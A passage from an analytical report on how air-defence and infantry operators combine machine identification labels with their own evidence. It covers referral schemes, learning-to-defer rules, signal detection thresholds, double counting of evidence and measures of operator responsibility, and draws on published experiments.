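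The evidence that referral beats manual labelling at high load is fairly strong (p = .005). The evidence that it beats override is weaker (p = .074). A difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the two arrangements were equally good, and this was one of a dozen comparisons. The individual scores also look less convincing than the average. Thirteen participants did better with referral, seven with override, and four scored the same. Two people account for more than half of the total difference.

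The practical difference is small too. At high load, referral produced 6.4 percentage points more optimal responses than override. Because the extra cue is wrong 24% of the time, this amounts to about 3.3 points more correct labels among ties, or roughly one more per 100 aircraft overall. That could still matter a great deal if the aircraft is friendly.

The choice of what to measure also favoured referral. The researchers compared the arrangements only on ties, the same aircraft that referral pointed out. Participants in the referral session could also reverse the computer's labels on other aircraft, but the study does not report how often they did so. They may have neglected those aircraft while concentrating on the unknowns. In the override session, a random guess had the same symbol as a label on which all four cues agreed, so participants had to read the table to find the guesses. Marking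 the guesses on the display would have made override almost the same as referral.

Chinnis and colleagues called the study a pilot and its results tentative. Real crews have more training than these participants, but they seldom find out within seconds whether a decision was right. The researchers therefore proposed reducing the feedback in later experiments. Even with a light workload and instant feedback, participants missed about a quarter of the optimal responses. They may not have realised how good the extra cue was, or they may have had trouble weighing it against the others.

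### What referral misses

The simulation's probabilities determine how much an ideal operator could have added, including on the aircraft for which Chinnis and colleagues reported no results. Each of the computer's cues has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in favour of the side it points to, and the extra cue has a ratio of 0.76 / 0.24 = 3.17. If the computer's cues split three to one, two cancel out and the other two have a combined ratio of 1.5² = 2.25. The extra cue is stronger than that, so the operator should follow it. If all four agree, their combined ratio is 1.5⁴ = 5.06, so the operator should keep the computer's label even if the extra cue contradicts it.

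| Split of the computer's cues | Share of aircraft | Computer alone is right | Best use of all five cues is right | Gain across all aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four to none | 15.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 0 |
| Three to one | 49.9% | 69.2% | 76.0% | 3.4 points |
| Two to two | 34.6% | 50.0% | 76.0% | 9.0 points |
| All aircraft | 100% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 12.4 points |

Referring the ties captures 9.0 of the possible 12.4 points. The other 3.4 would come from the 20% of aircraft on which the computer has a three-to-one majority and the extra cue points the other way. The extra cue is right on 58.5% of these aircraft and the computer on 41.5%, so on average the operator should reverse the computer's label. But the computer refers only ties, so it labels these aircraft itself.

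If the operator handles only the aircraft the computer refers, the best possible accuracy is therefore 73.8%. An operator who ignored the computer and followed the extra cue on every aircraft would be right 76% of the time. In this simulation, referral saves the operator work but loses some accuracy.

Comparing a person's accuracy with a machine's is not enough to decide whether to use both. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of a machine's information as the value of both sources together minus the value of what the person already has. The computer in the simulation is 14.8 points better than guessing, but it adds only 1.2 points to a person who always follows the extra cue. Improving such a machine may not help the person much if it improves only on cases the person already gets right.

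The benefit of extra information can also vary between cases in ways an average doesn't show. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes one measure of what a piece of information adds across all cases and another for individual cases. In the simulation, a perfectly used extra cue adds an average of 12.4 points across all aircraft, but it adds 26 points when the computer's four cues are tied and nothing when they agree.

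Which aircraft deserve the operator's attention also depends on how common hostile aircraft are. Suppose that one aircraft in ten is hostile instead of one in two, and that both kinds of error are still equally bad. When the computer's cues are tied, an extra cue from the operator pointing to "hostile" raises the probability that the aircraft is hostile only from 10% to 26%, so holding fire is right whatever the extra cue shows. A three-to-one majority for "hostile" doesn't justify firing either, even if the extra cue also points to "hostile". The operator's evidence can change the decision only when all four of the computer's cues point to "hostile", because the probability is then 36% and the extra cue can raise it to 64%.

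Under those conditions, it would be useful to refer the 3.6% of aircraft for which all the computer's cues indicate "hostile", but not those with tied cues. Conflicting cues were a good sign of uncertainty in 1985 because half the aircraft were hostile. More generally, an aircraft is worth referring if the operator's evidence could move the probability that it is hostile across the threshold for firing.

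### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers study this choice under the name "learning to defer". A program learns from past cases how to label new ones and when to hand a case to a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, which included the human expert's errors when measuring the system's performance. Before that, a program could decline to answer when its confidence was low, but the rule for declining did not depend on whether a person would do better.

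Let x be everything the program observes about a target. Let η(x) be the probability that the program's best label is right for targets that look like x, and α(x) the probability that the person's label would be right for the same targets. If each referral also has a cost c, the best rule is to refer the target when

α(x) − c > η(x)

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives a general form of this rule and attributes it to C. K. Chow's work of 1970. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several experts and no referral cost, the program should pick the expert with the highest α(x) and defer only if that expert is more accurate than the program. An air-defence battery might use such a rule to choose between its own operator and battalion headquarters.

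To apply the rule, the program needs only a record of how often people were right on each kind of target, not access to the person's evidence. In the 1985 simulation, an operator who always follows the extra cue is right 76% of the time, however the computer's cues split. The program is right on 50% of ties, 69.2% of three-to-one splits and 83.5% of unanimous cases. If referrals carry no penalty, the program should therefore refer ties and three-to-one splits, which together make up 84.5% of aircraft, and accuracy would reach the maximum of 77.2%.

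This answer changes when the operator's time is taken into account. Referring a three-to-one split raises the chance of a correct label by 6.8 percentage points, so it takes about 15 such referrals to gain one more correct label, compared with about four for ties. If interrupting the operator is worthwhile only when it raises that chance by more than 10 points, for example, then only ties are worth referring, as in the 1985 design.

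The penalty for referring a target depends on how busy the operator is. At the simulation's high load, referring everything except the unanimous cases would give the operator a decision every 4.7 seconds, close to the pace at which manual performance fell to 61.3%. The operator would probably lose more on the ties than they could gain on the three-to-one splits. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats deferral in this way, with a limited number of experts and a penalty that depends on their workload. A battery could likewise refer three-to-one splits when there are few targets but only ties when there are many.

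The rule also requires α(x) for real people, who are less accurate than the ideal operator. Under referral at high load, the 1985 participants were right on about 61% of ties. If they were no better on three-to-one splits, where the computer is right 69.2% of the time, referring those aircraft to them would have made the labels less accurate. They may well have been better, since they could also see the majority among the computer's cues, but the published results don't show whether they were.

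α(x) also changes over time, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces it with a time-dependent value. In the simulation, enemy pilots could fly round and approach from the friendly side. If that reduced the extra cue's accuracy from 76% to 65%, the ideal operator would still do better than the computer on ties but worse on three-to-one splits. A program that still used the old figure would keep referring both kinds of case to the operator. Fatigue could have the same effect even if the enemy's behaviour did not change.

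Another option is to ask the operator for the missing fact and let the program decide. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a medical example with four possible outcomes. The program has the patient's vital signs, which narrow the outcomes to two. The patient's spoken history determines which of the two is right, but it is available only through the doctor. If either the program or the doctor decides alone, the other's information goes unused. A program that receives both the vital signs and the history predicts the outcome perfectly.

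In 1985, Chinnis and colleagues raised the same possibility by asking when a person should serve merely as an additional "sensor" for the computer. In their simulation, a participant could have typed "left" or "right", and the computer could have combined that answer with its own cues. This would reach 77.2% without anyone having to judge how much the extra cue was worth, but it works only if the designers know which question to ask.

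### Testing whether people add information

Before deciding which targets to refer, designers need to know whether operators contribute anything beyond the machine's cues. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied doctors who were less accurate than a simple score but still had information that the score lacked.

Doctors had to decide whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard risk score uses nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure, but leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can find out by asking. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right 79% of the time. But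 the doctors were being cautious, and they missed about 1% of the patients who needed admission, while the rule missed 27%.

To test whether the doctors used information beyond the nine facts, the researchers paired patients who had the same values for all nine. They then swapped the two decisions in a random selection of pairs and counted the errors that would have resulted, repeating this 1,000 times. If the doctors had used only the nine facts, swapping decisions between matched patients would have left the number of errors about the same.

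Among 1,000 exactly matched pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2 (p < .001). In the other 956 pairs, a swap made no difference because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. The test therefore shows that the doctors knew something the score did not use, but it doesn't show that this knowledge would change many decisions.

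An air force could run the same test on its operators by pairing recorded tracks that have identical cues. The tracks would need to come from exercises, because in combat nobody may ever learn the identity of an aircraft that flew away. The 1985 experiment was a simple version of this test. The computer rates all ties as equally uncertain, so an operator who scores above 50% on them must have used something the computer did not.

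Exact matches become rare when a program uses many detailed measurements. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replaced them with groups of cases that no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. Within such a group, every algorithm's output has a covariance of nearly zero with the truth. (Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and zero if there is no linear relationship between them.) If the human judgement does vary with the truth inside the group, it contains something that the algorithms don't capture. Writing ε for the largest covariance that still counts as "nearly zero", they proved that in each group

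error using the human judgement + 4 × Cov(truth, judgement)² ≤ error of the best algorithm + 2ε

Here "error" is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. In the 1985 simulation, for example, the computer's best prediction for every tie using only its four cues is 50%, which gives an error of 0.25. With the extra cue it would predict 76% or 24%, and the error would fall by 0.0676 to 0.1824. The covariance between the extra cue and the truth is 0.13, and the reduction in error equals 4 × 0.13².

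Alur and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But in 148 of the 500 X-rays, all eight algorithms reported a collapse, and the radiologists could still partly separate the true cases from the false ones. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients without a collapse but missed 16% of those with one.

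This is weaker support for referral than it may seem. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The algorithms answered "yes" every time, so they were right on 106. Two of the radiologists were right on 107 and the third on 97. Referring all these cases to a radiologist would hardly have reduced the number of errors, and might have increased it. It would have replaced false alarms with missed cases, which is worthwhile only if false alarms are the more serious mistake. They often are in air defence, where a false alarm can mean shooting down a friendly aircraft.

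The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no extra cue in the 1985 sense. They read the same image differently from all eight algorithms. A better algorithm might learn to read it as they did, but no algorithm can recover a fact missing from its data.

The groups can also determine which cases to refer to an operator. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) divided the bleeding patients into seven groups. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the doctor. One policy left the decision to the doctor only in the group where doctors added the most information, which automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who didn't need admission, while doctors alone admitted 77.0%, but it also admitted only 97.4% of those who did need it, below the 99% that medical guidelines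 expect.

Those figures probably overstate the policy's benefit. The researchers evaluated all 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients and then picked out attractive ones, so some of the apparent advantage may be luck. Using the doctors' judgement in every group reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. The method also assumes that conditions stay the same as in the past data, which is sometimes reasonable in hospitals but less so against an enemy with good reason to change tactics.

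### When the program cannot tell where it is weak

The deferral rule depends on how well the program estimates its own accuracy. In the 1985 simulation, a tie showed that the computer's label was a guess. A trained classifier usually gives no such sign, so the rule relies on the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer. Designers can also train a second program to predict the classifier's errors.

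The second program's learned estimate doesn't reliably work better than plain confidence for choosing which cases to refer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) compared the two in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, using predictions of harmful heat in the Columbia River. The learned estimate was slightly better at ranking errors above correct answers, scoring 0.889 against 0.869 for plain confidence (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But referring cases by plain confidence led to a lower average cost, 0.416 per day compared with 0.567. When they repeated the comparison with 12 ready-made classifiers, the learned estimate did better on six.

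A program may also learn to refer targets for the wrong reason. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested two learned methods on medical images. Both at first referred images that the classifier had got wrong, but one method's choices got worse once it referred about 15% of images, and the other's once it referred about 40%. One had learned to refer mostly images that showed disease, whether or not the classifier was right. An air-defence program with the same flaw would send the operator whatever looked hostile, and would not make a second look any more likely for friendly aircraft with wrong labels.

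Confidence is least useful when the incoming data changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models on pictures degraded by effects such as cloud and motion blur. On clean pictures, confidence was a reasonable guide to whether an answer was right. As the degradation worsened, setting aside the least confident 10% of answers stopped improving the accuracy of the rest, and for the most overconfident models it made the rest less accurate. The models gave wrong answers with high confidence on many of the degraded pictures, so referring only low-confidence answers to an operator would leave those errors in place.

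A sensor fault can do the same to a much simpler program. Suppose the IFF cue in the 1985 simulation sticks at "hostile" for every aircraft, and the computer still counts it as one of its four cues. The computer then labels 35.2% of friendly aircraft "hostile" without referring them, up from 17.9%, but the share of all aircraft that it refers rises only from 34.6% to 36.0%. At high load, the operator would still see an "unknown" about every 11 seconds, so the number of referrals would give no reason to suspect a fault.

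Whether the operator could correct those labels depends on where the operator's evidence comes from. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that a decision maker can guarantee an improvement when the errors of the person and the machine are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be right where the other is wrong. They add that people routinely fail to achieve such gains in practice. An operator who relies on the stuck IFF reading will tend to make the same errors as the computer. The side of the screen where an aircraft appears doesn't depend on the interrogator, so that cue would still be right 76% of the time. But the operator would have to apply it to aircraft that the computer had already labelled "hostile" without referring them.

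## How operators weigh the machine's label against their own information

An operator who has both a label from the machine and some evidence of their own has to decide how much weight to give each. Relying on only one wastes the information in the other. Probability theory gives the best weighting, and experiments with soldiers, students and radiologists give some idea of how close people come to it.

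### How much evidence the operator should demand

Signal detection theory describes decisions in which someone must separate real targets from things that resemble them. It treats the operator's impression of an aircraft as a score. Hostile aircraft score higher on average than friendly ones, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap, so the operator can't be sure. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the operator's sensitivity, or d′. The operator fires when the score exceeds a threshold. Two operators with the same sensitivity can make very different mistakes if their thresholds differ.

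Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply the theory to a weapon that labels targets and an operator who can accept or reverse each label. The operator should fire when the likelihood ratio of their own evidence exceeds

P(friendly) / P(hostile) × cost of firing on a friend / cost of missing a hostile

The machine's label changes the probabilities that an aircraft is hostile or friendly, and therefore how strong the operator's own evidence must be to justify firing. Suppose that hostile and friendly aircraft are equally common, that the machine labels about 80% of each correctly, and that firing on a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as missing a hostile one. Without a label, the operator's evidence must be more than 1 × 10 = 10 times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is friendly. After a "hostile"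 label, the aircraft has a 20% chance of being friendly and an 80% chance of being hostile, so the threshold falls to 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. After a "friend" label, it rises to 4 × 10 = 40.

The table gives the consequences for 100 hostile and 100 friendly aircraft. It assumes that an operator who worked alone and treated both errors as equally bad would be right 80% of the time, the same as the machine. Each missed hostile loses one point and each friend fired on loses ten.

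| What the operator does | Hostiles fired on | Friends fired on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fires on every "hostile" label | 80 | 20 | 220 |
| Ignores the label (threshold 10) | 30 | 1.4 | 84 |
| Uses the label correctly (thresholds 2.5 and 40) | 51 | 1.8 | 66 |
| Thinks the machine is right 95% of the time (thresholds 0.53 and 190) | 71 | 6.5 | 93 |

Firing on every "hostile" label is worse than never firing, because the label makes the odds that a target is hostile only 4 to 1, and a shot is justified only at 10 to 1 or better. The last row shows over-reliance, which human-factors researchers call misuse. An operator who trusts the machine too much fires on more than three times as many friends as one who uses the label correctly, and does worse overall than one who ignores it. Ignoring a useful label is under-reliance, or disuse, and the penalty for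 it here is 18 points.

Using the label correctly slightly increases the number of friends fired on, from 1.4 to 1.8, because the label makes more shots worth taking and a few of those extra shots are mistakes. A force that introduces such an aid mainly to reduce friendly fire would have to set a higher threshold than this weighting of errors implies.

A label also contains less information than the score behind it. If both kinds of error were equally bad, this operator would be right about 86% of the time with the machine's label. According to a formula that Douer and Meyer take from earlier work, two independent sources with sensitivities d′₁ and d′₂ have a combined sensitivity of at most √(d′₁² + d′₂²). At that maximum, the operator would be right 88% of the time, but only if the machine showed the operator its full score.

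### Counting the same evidence twice

These thresholds are correct only if the operator's evidence is independent of the machine's. Douer and Meyer assume this and suggest it may hold when one relies on what a target looks like and the other on its electromagnetic signature. But in an air-defence battery, the operator often looks at the same readings the computer used to produce the label.

In the earlier calculation, a missing IFF reply multiplied the odds of hostility by 19.8 and raised its probability from 10% to 69%. Suppose the computer labels the aircraft "hostile" for this reason alone. The operator checks the readings, sees that there was no reply, and takes this as confirmation. The operator has now counted the missing reply twice, multiplying the odds by 19.8 × 19.8 = 392, and believes that they are 44 to 1, or 98%. If the required level is 10 to 1, the operator decides to shoot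 when the correct decision is to hold fire, because 31% of aircraft with the same readings are friendly.

The correct likelihood ratio for the operator's evidence is the ratio among aircraft with the same label. If the label depends entirely on the missing reply, every aircraft labelled "hostile" is silent, so the operator's own observation of that silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

When the computer uses several cues, its label overlaps only partly with each one. In the 1985 simulation, each of the computer's four cues had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 by itself. Among aircraft that the computer labelled "hostile" by a majority of those cues, the IFF cue pointed to "hostile" for 79% of the friendly aircraft and 82% of the hostile ones. An operator who checked the IFF cue after seeing the label should therefore have given that cue a ratio of only 1.04. The extra cue kept its full ratio of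 3.17 because the computer had not used it.

To weigh evidence correctly, an operator needs to know which data the label was based on as well as how accurate the label is. An officer who has watched a track, read its altitude and checked for a reply may think that these observations independently support the computer's conclusion, when the computer had already used all of them to reach it.

### A device that can only recognise friends

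*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian research project on an identification device for infantry. The device has a laser interrogator on the soldier's rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. If no coded reply comes, it shows "unknown". As with aircraft, this does not prove that the target is hostile.

The meaning of "unknown" depends on how often friends fail to reply. Suppose half the people a soldier aims at are hostile, no enemy ever triggers a reply, and a quarter of friends do not reply. Out of 100 enemies and 100 friends, the device shows "unknown" for 125 people, 80% of whom are enemies. If half the friends do not reply, the share falls to 67%, though the display is identical. If friendly fire is ten times as bad as a missed enemy, the soldier also needs other evidence to justify firing. That evidence would have to be at least 2.5 times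 as likely to appear when the target is an enemy as when the target is a friend in the first situation, and at least 5 times as likely in the second.

In an experiment published in 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied how people respond to this signal. Twenty-four participants did a simulated identification task with and without an aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told only half the participants what it was. For each condition, they calculated the best threshold and compared it with the one participants seemed to use, which they inferred from how often participants shot enemies and friends.

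Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their thresholds more appropriately. Bryant reports that those who had to work it out found it difficult. Trust in the aid correlated with how reliable participants believed it was and with how much they relied on it, but belief and reliance weren't highly correlated with each other. Bryant concluded that trust links the two. That is possible, but with 24 people the correlations are too imprecise to establish a causal chain, and a strong chain should also have produced a visible correlation between belief and reliance.

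Soldiers probably also have difficulty estimating reliability in combat, where they get much less feedback than in a simulation. The remedy is harder to transfer because the experimenters set the reliability and could state it exactly, whereas an army would have to estimate it for a particular day and place. A percentage also becomes wrong when the proportion of enemies changes. If a quarter of friends still fail to reply but only one person in ten is hostile, the share of "unknowns" who are enemies falls from 80% to 31%. Telling soldiers how often friends fail to reply would be safer, since that figure doesn't depend on how many enemies are present.

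The Toronto group also checked whether its simulated aid was a fair substitute for the prototypes, which differed in how the soldier activated them and in the form of their feedback. These differences affected how much participants trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it. In a later experiment, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson varied how the display presented reliability. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol combined identity and reliability than when the display showed the two separately. They were also better at telling enemies from friends when the symbol visibly degraded as reliability fell.

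### Do people trust these aids too much?

In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), Dzindolet and colleagues looked for over-reliance by showing 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asking whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At every level of reliability, misuse (over-reliance) was more common than disuse (under-reliance).

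This result is less alarming than it sounds, because even a perfect decision maker will follow many wrong labels. If both errors are equally bad and the machine is right 80% of the time, the best policy for the operator in the table is to follow 49% of the wrong labels and reject 5% of the right ones. If the machine is right only 60% of the time, the figures are 27% and 14%. The operator follows so many wrong labels because they can't tell in advance which labels are wrong and have good reason to lean towards all of them. More misuse than disuse therefore doesn't prove that operators trust the machine too much. Comparing their decisions with a calculated threshold, as in the Toronto experiment, is a better test.

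The task also differed from combat identification because students looked for a hidden figure in a photograph but did not have to decide which side it was on or whether to shoot.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports an experiment closer to real use, in which 12 soldiers took part in live-fire trials using M16A2 rifles and an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable. The number of friendly targets they engaged depended strongly on the aid's reliability (p < .001) and on how obscured their vision was (p = .002). The effect of the aid also depended on how well they could see. There was no detectable effect on the number of enemy targets missed, though 12 soldiers are too few to rule out a modest one. Contrary to expectation, using the aid caused no practical increase in reaction time.

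This is better evidence about soldiers than tests with slides because it involved bullets and real sights, but no enemy shoots back on a range. The Canadian project planned to test its findings in a field exercise but had to give up. Organisers design exercises to train units and were reluctant to change them for a controlled comparison. At one candidate exercise, Bold Quest Plus, held in Florida in July 2008, the forward air controllers made key identification decisions but contributed no data because they belonged to the team running the exercise. Bryant describes the project's own simulator, a modified version of the game Unreal Tournament, as low in realism.

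### How people move the threshold

An operator's threshold should also change with the situation. In an experiment by Famewo, Zobarich and Bruyn Martin, which Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and met 48 figures one at a time. Before some blocks of trials they read a briefing about a general threat. The briefing made them report more hostile contacts, but did not make them significantly more accurate, and they identified slightly more friends and neutrals as hostile. (This last effect was only marginal statistically.)

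Lowering the threshold after a warning isn't a mistake if the warning is true. The earlier example required a ratio of 10 at even odds, but it requires only 3.3 if three people in four are hostile. But a false or outdated warning lowers the threshold by just as much, and nothing about the individual target corrects the error.

Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, examined what happens when cues become less dependable. Participants stood at a fixed point in a simulated scene and shot at figures they took to be enemies. Uniforms, equipment, behaviour and an identification system distinguished the two sides. In some blocks, either friends or enemies had a cue that did not fit their side. The researchers varied whether this cue was visual or behavioural, and whether it was easy or hard to notice.

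Participants' ability to tell friend from enemy did not change significantly, but their thresholds for firing did. They became slightly more willing to fire when enemies had uncertain cues, and much more reluctant when friends had them. The uncertainty changed the proportion of enemies they shot but did not significantly change the proportion of friends.

These findings can't all be exactly true. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is

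d′ = z(share of enemies shot) − z(share of friends shot)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If participants shoot 10% of friends throughout, and the share of enemies they shoot falls from 90% to 80%, then d′ falls from 2.56 to 2.12. Either sensitivity or the rate of friendly fire must therefore have changed by an amount too small for the experiment to detect. Bryant's earlier summary of the project did report more shots at friends when a noticeable cue on friends was uncertain. The full report, published four months later, found no such effect and deserves more weight, but it is not strong evidence that uncertain cues leave friendly fire unchanged.

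Soldiers in combat may also be less cautious than the participants were. Participants lost nothing personally by letting an enemy go, while a soldier who hesitates may be killed. The same uncertainty about whether a target is a friend could therefore raise a soldier's threshold for firing less, or not at all.

### People who know something the algorithm does not

In the rifle experiments, the operator's own evidence was usually what they could see of the target. Studies outside the military have looked more directly at people who know a specific fact that an algorithm lacks.

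In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's forecasts. Participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm had not taken into account. The best policy was to depart from the forecast when this information mattered and to follow it otherwise. Participants instead tended to average their own estimate with the algorithm's, using much the same weights every time. This raised their prediction error by 20–61%.

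An operator who always gives the machine's estimate the same weight will rely on it too little in some cases and too much in others. Suppose hostile and friendly aircraft are equally common, and the machine puts the probability that an aircraft is hostile at 80%. An operator with no other information about the aircraft would estimate 50%, and averaging the two gives 65%, which is too low. Later, the machine gives another aircraft the same 80%, but the operator has heard on the radio that a damaged friendly aircraft is returning and from this alone would estimate 2%. The average is now 41%, but the correct figure is about 8% if the two sources are independent.

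Balakrishnan and colleagues found that knowing which facts the algorithm used cut people's error by 25%. In another experiment, participants learned to start from the algorithm's forecast and use their private information only to decide how far to depart from it. This cut their error by 34%. The second approach follows the logic of Bayes' rule, in which the label sets the starting odds and the operator adjusts them using only evidence the machine lacks.

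The tendency to average probably applies well beyond sales forecasts, but the amount of harm it does elsewhere can't be inferred from them. A small error in a forecast does a little harm, whereas an error changes a decision to fire only if it takes the operator across the threshold for firing. In the example above, neither 41% nor 8% would justify a shot. Participants in the experiment also knew that their private information was genuine, while a radio message in combat may concern a different aircraft.

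In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw an algorithm's predictions for a chest X-ray and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm did not use. The history improved diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently improve them, even though the algorithm was good enough that they should have.

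The researchers compared each radiologist's answers with those obtained by combining the evidence using Bayes' rule. Radiologists gave the algorithm's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also double-counted evidence by treating the prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

The two mistakes have opposite effects but do not reliably cancel. In the IFF example, an operator who gave the computer's label half its proper weight on the logarithmic scale, and then added the missing reply at full weight, would multiply the odds by 19.8 × √19.8 = 88. That is far less than 392 but still more than four times too high. If the machine really lacked a cue, underweighting its label would only lose information.

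Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training or design can correct these mistakes, giving a case to the radiologist or the algorithm alone is usually better than giving it to a radiologist who sees the algorithm's prediction. In principle, this supports referral over override. Radiologists resemble trained air-defence crews more than online participants do, and the study suggests that expertise alone doesn't prevent double counting. But the radiologists faced no adversary and could take minutes over an image. Less time might make a crew rely more on the label, so the finding that people give the machine too little weight is the least likely to hold in combat.

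### How much of the decision is the operator's

If the operator nearly always ends up agreeing with the machine, it is doubtful how much the operator contributes. Douer and Meyer propose a measure of this, which they call comparative causal responsibility. It is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known:

responsibility = H(action | machine) / H(action)

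H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an action that happens with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. A responsibility of zero means the machine's information completely determines the action, and a responsibility of 1 means the action is independent of that information.

For example, the operator in the table who used the label correctly fires on 26% of all aircraft, so the entropy of the action is 0.83 bits. This operator fires 51% of the time after a "hostile" label, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and 1.9% of the time after a "friend" label, which leaves 0.13 bits. The two labels are equally common, so the average uncertainty is 0.57 bits. Responsibility is 0.57 / 0.83, or 68%. It is 41% for the operator who thought the machine was right 95% of the time.

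The operator's share of responsibility falls quickly as the machine improves relative to the operator. In Douer and Meyer's main calculations, where one target in five is hostile, the share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive, so that with a neutral threshold and working alone, it would be right 93% of the time and the operator 69%. Their formulas then give the operator about 2% of the responsibility. The operator has full authority to reverse any label, but the best policy in this case is to do so for about two targets in a thousand.

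Douer and Meyer's model gives the same value whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless the operator stops it, because the operator has the same information and the final decision in both cases. This result depends on the model leaving out time. If the operator needs ten seconds to decide but has only four, the weapon will fire under the veto arrangement but not under the approval arrangement.

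The low figures assume that the designers and the operator agree on how bad each error is. If they disagree, the operator's share of responsibility can rise. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator but their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, the share rises from less than 10% to 40–50%, because the machine's labels no longer match the operator's goals. This could easily happen in air defence if designers worried more about missing attackers and crews worried more about hitting friendly aircraft. In Douer and Meyer's main example, firing on a wrong target counts as less serious than missing a right one. They report that other values don't change their conclusions as long as both sides share them.

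The calculation also assumes that the operator is rational and knows exactly how accurate the machine is, that the operator's evidence is independent of the machine's, and that conditions stay constant. A hidden fault violates at least two of these assumptions, and a responsibility figure calculated from the machine's old accuracy would not reveal the fault.

An operator can have a high responsibility score without using good judgement. One who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100%, since the machine's label would give no information about the action. Double counting can also raise the score. The general formula accounts for everything the machine observed, so an operator who merely reacted to the machine's own IFF reading would score zero. But the simplified version that Douer and Meyer apply to weapons counts only the final label as the machine's part, so an operator who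 reversed labels because of an IFF reading the computer had already used would get credit for an independent contribution.

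## Displays and procedures that reveal what the system does not know

An operator who doesn't know what evidence the machine used can't discount a dead sensor or avoid counting one reading twice. Designers can show that evidence on the screen, and commanders can add checks to a crew's routine. The remedies likely to work depend partly on how officers already treat missing or inconsistent cues.

### How naval officers use cues

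*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarised several studies of US Navy personnel who had worked in air defence aboard Aegis ships for an average of three and a half years. These officers knew of 18 cues but typically checked between 6 and 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important were where the aircraft came from, its IFF response, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to an airliner route, and its radar emissions.

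The officers began by guessing what kind of aircraft they had, such as an airliner or a military jet. Each guess came with what the researchers call a template, which is a set of cues to check, a range of expected values for each and a starting threat rating. When a value fell outside its range, the researchers saw no sign that anyone switched templates, and in about 36% of such cases the officers found an explanation for the odd value. But one odd value among the six main cues could change the threat rating, whatever the other cues showed, so a faulty IFF reading could change the rating of a friendly aircraft.

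The researchers turned these habits into a program. It checks the six main cues first and checks others only if one of the six has an unexpected value, defined as a reading outside the expected range. A missing reading doesn't fit that definition, so a program that followed it strictly might not check any further when a report was missing. The program's threat ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced officers at r = 0.71 (p = .022). These two figures imply only about ten data points, and the correlation accounts for half of the variation. Agreement with officers is also a limited test, since a program that imitated them well would copy their mistakes. However, the program and the officers both rated enemy aircraft as more threatening than friendly ones.

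In *Aggregating conclusive and inconclusive information*, Baranski and Petrusic (2010) asked participants to judge 36 simulated targets, each from ten cues that could be hostile, peaceful or inconclusive. They compared three ways of handling the inconclusive cues, which matter when, for example, a target has six hostile cues, one peaceful cue and three inconclusive ones.

| Treatment of the three inconclusive cues | Calculation | Share of evidence for "hostile" |
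|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 6 / 7 | 86% |
| Split them evenly between the two sides | 7.5 / 10 | 75% |
| Count them only in the total | 6 / 10 | 60% |

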